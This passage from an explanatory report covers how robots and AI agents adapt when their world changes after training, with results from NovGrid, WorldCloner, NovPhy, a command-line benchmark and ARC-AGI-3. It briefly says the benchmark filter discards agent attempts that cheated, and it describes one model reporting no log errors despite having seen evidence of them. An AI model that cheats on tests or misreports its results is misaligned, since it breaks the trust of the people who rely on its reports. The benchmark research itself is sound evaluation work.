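Whether the machine or the scene has changed matters more than whether the robot has legs or arms. Cully and colleagues' arm recovered quickly from broken joints. A stuck joint, like a missing leg, changes only the machine, so the machine can learn about it by moving. Kumar and colleagues' robot sometimes failed when the surroundings changed suddenly, such as when it dropped unexpectedly on a staircase, and they concluded that a reliable walking robot needs a camera. Makers of walking robots with cameras will face some of the same problems as makers of robot arms.

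One result doesn't fit this explanation. Changing an arm's starting pose reduced π0's performance more than any other change, even though a few joint angles fully describe the pose and a simulator can easily vary them. This is probably because the arms learned by copying successful demonstrations, which give little practice at starting from an odd position, whereas the walking robots learned by trial and error in conditions that kept changing. Part of the contrast therefore comes from training methods and should shrink as those improve.

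### What a fast recovery costs

A recovery that takes seconds can still be expensive if it depends on long preparation. If preparing a robot costs F, each recovery costs a further m, and the preparation serves n recoveries, the average cost per recovery is F/n + m.

For Cully and colleagues' robot, F is two weeks of computing, or about 20,000 minutes, and m is about one minute. If one robot breaks one leg, almost all of the time goes to preparation. But the map has to be computed only once for each robot design. If 1,000 robots of that design are each damaged 20 times, the preparation adds about one minute to each recovery.

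The computing can also cost very little money. If a desktop computer cost $1 an hour, an invented price, Kumar and colleagues' 27 hours of training would cost $27. That is less than the $200 price of a disruption in the earlier examples, even if the training covers only one kind of disruption.

The engineers cost far more. If four of them spent six months on the method at $10,000 a week each, A would be about $1 million. The published tests cover about ten kinds of ground and load, which makes A/b about $100,000, or 500 times G. The true breadth is probably larger, since nobody tested every surface the robot could walk on. A team that reuses the published method avoids much of that cost.

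LocoFormer provides the best evidence that the cost hasn't simply moved from recovery into training. Training it took 500 times as much computing as training a controller for a single robot, but it covered 100,000 robots, so the computing per robot fell by a factor of 200. If the cost had only moved, it would have risen in proportion to the number of robots. The saving matters less to a company that sells one model of robot, because it would pay 500 times as much for a controller that can also cope with a lost leg. If training an ordinary controller takes one day at the same $1 an hour, the company would pay about $12,000.

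G can also be high for this kind of disruption. Strapping stilts to a robot costs a few dollars, but sawing off its lower legs ruins expensive hardware, and the attacker must first get hold of the robot. Adapting to severe body damage may already cost less than causing it.

For arms, by contrast, adapting costs more than disrupting. At $1 per simulated example, Fei and colleagues' 20,000 examples would cost $20,000, or about $2,900 for each of the seven kinds of change, while bumping a camera or switching on a green lamp costs next to nothing. Even $20,000 is too low for A, because an arm that succeeds only 30% of the time from a new starting pose hasn't regained acceptable performance.

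LocoFormer needs few resources per body, but this also depends on a hand-designed generator of robot bodies. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such a generator may be hard to design for other skills. For a kitchen arm, it would have to produce objects that slide, bend, spill and break realistically, and do so efficiently enough for billions of attempts.

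## Agents in worlds whose rules change after training

When a robot arm fails in a rearranged kitchen, researchers often can't tell which change caused the failure, or whether any robot could have succeeded. In a simulated world, they can change one rule, solve the task to confirm that it is still possible, and count the steps a system takes to recover. They can also restart the same world as often as they like, so every system faces exactly the same change.

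### A door with a different key

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a set of such changes for a simple world of square cells. To demonstrate them, they trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to open a door with a key and reach a goal, using standard reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. They then changed which of two keys opened the door. The agent's performance collapsed and took about 300,000 more steps, or 60% of the original training, to level off. Even then, its reward reached only 0.8.

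A person would probably try the other key after one or two failures. The agent was slow because its network had learned a habit of going to one key and then to the door, rather than storing "the yellow key opens the door" as a separate fact that it could correct. When the habit stopped earning rewards, the agent had to come across the other key by chance many times before a new habit formed.

One remedy is to give the agent explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system whose rules each have a condition, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door opens. If the same rule fails twice in a row, the system treats the world as changed. It can correct the rule from a single observation, and the agent then practises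 partly in the actual environment and partly in an imagined one that follows the corrected rules.

The table shows how many steps each type of agent needed in the changed world to recover, averaged over three runs. The grid was larger than the one in the 2022 demonstration, which may be why the standard learner took longer. DreamerV2, the neural world model, uses a network instead of rules.

| Change | Standard learner | Neural world model | Rule-based world model |
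|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2.25 million | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
| Lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Never found the shortcut | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |

Both world models cut the number of steps by about half or more when the old route stopped working. For those two changes, WorldCloner's rules needed no fewer steps than the neural model, but they required much less computing. With the new key, the neural model updated its policy 382 million times and WorldCloner 1.63 million times.

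WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but it still needs almost a million steps to recover. This is because it used its rules only to generate practice for a neural network, which still had to unlearn its old behavior. An agent that planned directly from the corrected rules could use them at once.

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested how agents trained to gather materials and craft a pogo stick adapted when their world changed. A hybrid agent followed a plan based on written rules and used reinforcement learning only for the part of the plan that had stopped working. After the researchers put fences around the trees, the hybrid needed about 66,000 steps to recover, compared with about 702,000 for an agent that retrained its whole policy. But when they set the crafting table on fire, the hybrid took 252,000 steps and the other agent 127,000. The hybrid also ignored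 a new chest containing every ingredient it needed, because its old plan still worked.

At one step a second, even 66,000 steps would take a robot about 18 hours, and the 2.25 million steps for the changed key would take 26 days. Goel and colleagues point out that robots rarely get to practise for that long.

### People and programs in altered physics

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared programs with people on a version of *Angry Birds*, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The study made eight changes to the game, including reversing gravity, making some objects magnetic and moving the slingshot to the other side. It applied each change to five kinds of puzzle, such as rolling or dropping an object onto a pig.

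The 47 people had little experience of the game, and each got only four puzzles per change. They noticed 96% of the changes, usually on the first puzzle. With gravity reversed, they solved 92% of their last two puzzles. The 11 programs got 40 puzzles per change. With gravity reversed, the best of them, which fired at random, solved about 3%.

That result exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The researchers had given the learning programs a calculator for aiming, which assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, and the programs could not correct it. When some objects became magnetic, the best program solved 75% of puzzles, compared with 69% for people. The program's figure comes from its last 20 puzzles and the people's from their third and fourth, so people still learned much faster. But people also had at least 20 years of experience with falling and rolling objects,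 which the count of four puzzles leaves out.

Much of this research was part of a DARPA programme, which the agency's *SAIL-ON* page describes as a response to AI's difficulty with constantly changing conditions. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), some teams invented changes while others built agents to cope with them. This division makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test.

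DARPA doesn't seem to have published results for the whole programme, but *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's tests of one team's Monopoly agent. The agent played series of 100 games against three simple opponents, and the evaluator changed something partway through each series. The agent won 76% of games without changes. With changes, its win rate ranged from 29% to 94% across nine categories of change. Four equally good players would each win 25%, so the agent lost nearly all of its advantage in the worst category.

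Detecting a change didn't guarantee that the agent could cope with it. The agent detected 48% of the changes in the category where it performed worst. In another category, it detected only 32% but won 82% of its games, presumably because its usual strategy still worked.

### Breaking an assumption at the command line

All these agents learned from scratch in one small world, whereas language models start with far more knowledge, including a great deal about computers. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents based on language models cope when something changes at a computer's command line, where a user types instructions instead of clicking.

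The researchers wanted changes that mattered. Deleting a random file usually has no effect on a task, while deleting an essential one may make it impossible. Their automated process, called AGNI, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to look for changes between these extremes:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model examines the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a folder.
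3. It proposes changes that would make one of those assumptions false. It then builds the changed environment, leaving the instructions and the test for success alone, and writes a new solution.
4. AGNI runs both solutions. The old one has to fail and the new one has to work.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without knowing what has changed. At least one attempt has to succeed. AGNI rejects the task if any success didn't involve adapting to the change, or if any attempt cheated.

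In one task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in some log files. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which put an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. Nothing crashed, so the agent could discover the mistake only by questioning the result. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, did this, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files correctly. In one attempt, the stronger GPT-5.5 also noticed the suspicious zeros, but it repeated the search and reported that there were no errors or warnings.

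Building a valid test like this costs much more than breaking something. Making a folder read-only takes one command, and someone who only wants to cause trouble can do it without any checks. To keep the change as a test, AGNI needs eight more attempts by GPT-5.5, a new solution and several checks. Rejected candidates add to the cost. If each attempt cost $1, for example, the eight attempts alone would cost $8, while the command costs almost nothing.

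### How much seven models lost

Singh and colleagues collected 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three existing sets. Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost and, in brackets, its success rates before and after the change.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | TB-Lite | Endless Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1 (88.8% → 79.7%) | 21.5 (93.2% → 71.7%) | 22.5 (97.0% → 74.5%) |
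| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.3 (75.9% → 46.6%) | 25.5 (65.0% → 39.5%) | 32.6 (94.5% → 61.9%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.4 (73.8% → 61.4%) | 25.3 (83.6% → 58.3%) | 18.0 (92.7% → 74.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.0 (66.0% → 54.0%) | 20.8 (70.2% → 49.3%) | 15.1 (89.4% → 74.2%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.7 (28.0% → 13.3%) | 35.1 (52.7% → 17.6%) | 49.2 (78.6% → 29.4%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 23.4 (40.0% → 16.6%) | 31.7 (48.3% → 16.6%) | 36.4 (71.9% → 35.5%) |
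| Mistral-Large-3 | 14.3 (21.1% → 6.9%) | 22.1 (32.4% → 10.3%) | 40.9 (64.5% → 23.6%) |
| Average | 16.5 (56.2% → 39.8%) | 26.0 (63.6% → 37.6%) | 30.7 (84.1% → 53.4%) |

The gap between scores on the original and changed tasks can make a weak model look adaptable. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14.3 points, but that was two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth. Scores on the original tasks aren't a reliable guide to adaptability either. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones.

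AGNI's filter also affects the scores. It keeps only changes that GPT-5.5 can overcome at least once in eight attempts, so the tests leave out changes that are possible to handle but too hard for that model. If AGNI rejected one such change for every three it kept, counting the rejected ones as failures would lower GPT-5.5's score on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 74.5% to about 56%. But AGNI also lowers the scores by discarding harmless changes, which are probably the most common kind on a real computer. The scores therefore don't measure how often a company's agents will fail after an ordinary software update.

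When the stronger models adapted, they did so quickly. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took on average only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed Endless Terminals tasks than on the originals. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of steps that agents on a grid needed, even allowing for how much more a command-line turn can do than a single step. The models had an advantage, because they had presumably read about text encodings and file permissions during training, even though the changes were new to the task.

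### Thinking longer and knowing what changed

More reasoning before each action usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 41.5% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks with low reasoning effort and 61.9% with high effort. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% with the same change. Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort (74.7%) and fell to 70.8% with high effort. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.5%, better than GPT-5.4-mini with high effort.

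The researchers also told the agents exactly what had changed, without suggesting how to respond. This recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance, ranging from 59% to 82% across the models, so most of the difficulty lay in working out the change during the task. The remaining 28% suggests that some agents couldn't cope even when they knew what was wrong. Waymo's staff give its cars similar help when they mark part of the city as blacked out.

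Many agents noticed a problem without finding its cause. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and found a way around it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated an approach that had already failed in 41% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 10%. These figures depend on GPT-5.5's own reading of the records, so they may be somewhat biased.

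### Training on changed tasks

If agents fail because they rarely encounter changes in training, training them on changed tasks should help. Singh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used AGNI to make 4,000 changed tasks and trained copies of the model on different mixtures of 8,000 tasks. The table shows success rates on Endless Terminals tasks that weren't used in training.

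| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with the agent stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model much better at ordinary tasks but barely helped it with changed ones. When changed tasks replaced half of the training tasks, the model scored about two and a half times as high on new changes as it did after ordinary training, and almost as high on ordinary tasks. In the last row, the agent also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising, which seems to have encouraged it to look for causes. Extra rewards for these behaviours added less than one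 point at best.

This is good evidence that adapting an agent once can prepare it for changes it wasn't trained on. But the same process generated the training and test changes, and the benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, where the success rate on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Changes generated by a different process would be a harder test of how broadly the adaptation works.

The study also suggests that models may improve on changed tasks without training on them. A training method called ECHO had the model also learn to predict what the computer would print after each command. With ECHO, training on ordinary tasks alone raised the model's score on changed tasks to 26.3%, nearly as high as the standard method reached with 4,000 changed tasks added. An agent that expects a particular output is more likely to notice when it gets a different one. Driving models likewise learned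 more from the same recordings when they also had to predict the next camera images.

### Games without instructions

The command-line tasks change one thing in a familiar kind of world. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents in games they have never seen and gives them no instructions. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, an agent can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

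Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so they require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that progress took more than luck, the foundation ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps and required that these programs never complete any level after the first. It also compared the games with one another, since two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions.

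The score measures how efficiently an agent learns. Let h be the number of actions that a typical person needed to finish a level on first playing the game, and a the number the agent took. If a is greater than h, the agent gets (h/a)² of the credit for that level. With h = 40, an agent that takes 80 actions gets 25% and one that takes 400 gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count. Later levels have more weight, according to *Schema* (2026).

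This standard is extremely harsh on older methods. If a person needed 50 steps to work out the changed key on the grid, an agent that took 300,000 would score about 0.000003%. An agent that scores below 1% may therefore have finished more than 1% of the levels, but very slowly.

People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, according to R&D World, but cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AI has reached general intelligence, because the games are limited in scope and involve no chance.

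The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, the model no longer had to work out the game again at every turn, and it followed a consistent strategy much better.

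Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% on the standard setup with reasoning effort set to maximum. Similarly, a longer memory of recent movement helped the walking robots more than a description of the robot's body did. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. But the adapted one is closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models and contains no hints about the games, so there is little reason to dismiss the higher score.

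On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model described each game as a compact set of logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented. WorldCloner used rules too, but its designers chose the form of those rules and supplied a list of objects. Even so, it needed a huge amount of practice to change its behaviour.

One objection is that the companies may have trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this probably happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being given it. For the new version, the foundation kept the scored games private and tried to make them unlike anything public. Even if the models practised on invented games, that practice prepared them for games they hadn't seen, a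 breadth that most repairs to driverless cars seem to lack.

### What a new game costs

GPT-6 Astra's run on the 55 games ARC Prize uses for its official tests cost $26,098 on the standard setup (about $475 per game) and $18,817 on the adapted one (about $342 per game). Human testers received $115 for a session in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which is at most about $18 per game. GPT-6 Astra therefore cost roughly 20 times as much as a person even on the cheaper setup.

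Having GPT-6 Astra learn and play the game cost $342, which may still be less than the game cost to make. ARC Prize set up its own studio, where developers wrote a plan for each game, built a prototype and tested it on colleagues and then on outsiders. If a game took one developer two weeks at a hypothetical $3,000 a week, it cost $6,000, about 18 times as much. Most of that expense goes on making the game original, fair and solvable, which an opponent who only wants to cause a failure doesn't have to do. The $342 also leaves out the cost of training the model, though OpenAI can spread that over all its customers' uses of the model.

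### From games to machines

These results support Cotra's argument that a generally competent system could take on a job it has never done and improve by trial and error. But trial and error is unusually easy in ARC-AGI-3. A robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop or start over. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has an undo action, and it can also restart the current level with one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

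Suppose each experimental action by a physical machine has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious damage. A machine that needs two experiments will avoid damage 99.8% of the time, and one that needs 100 will avoid it about 90% of the time. One that needs 300,000 will almost certainly break something. Recent agents' efficiency is therefore an advance for physical work, because many tasks that once took hundreds of thousands of experiments now take about 100 or fewer. Efficiency helps less where one bad attempt can ruin the equipment, as with Cotra and Lee's power plants. An agent there would have to recognise which experiments are dangerous before trying them, and the benchmark doesn't reward that separately.

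The games also stand still while an agent thinks, whereas a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Slow reasoning could still help a machine that can wait safely. A car stopped at a police roadblock has time to work out what the officers want, and a mining robot can study a jammed conveyor for an hour. A car that has just started to skid has no time for slow reasoning, so it needs a fast controller that can already handle skids.

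The games also give an agent the exact colour of every cell, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one failed key is enough to show that a lock has changed. A camera image is noisier, and a gripper may hold a cup on one attempt and drop it on the next. An agent would have to repeat some experiments to tell a changed rule from bad luck. If a grip normally fails 10% of the time and a new coating on the cups raises that to 30%, the agent needs about 50 attempts to tell the two rates apart reliably.

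ARC Prize could measure part of this difference without building a robot. It could remove the undo and reset actions, make some moves fail at random and let the game continue while the agent thinks. If the agents' scores then fell much more than people's, the current results would be a poor guide to physical work.
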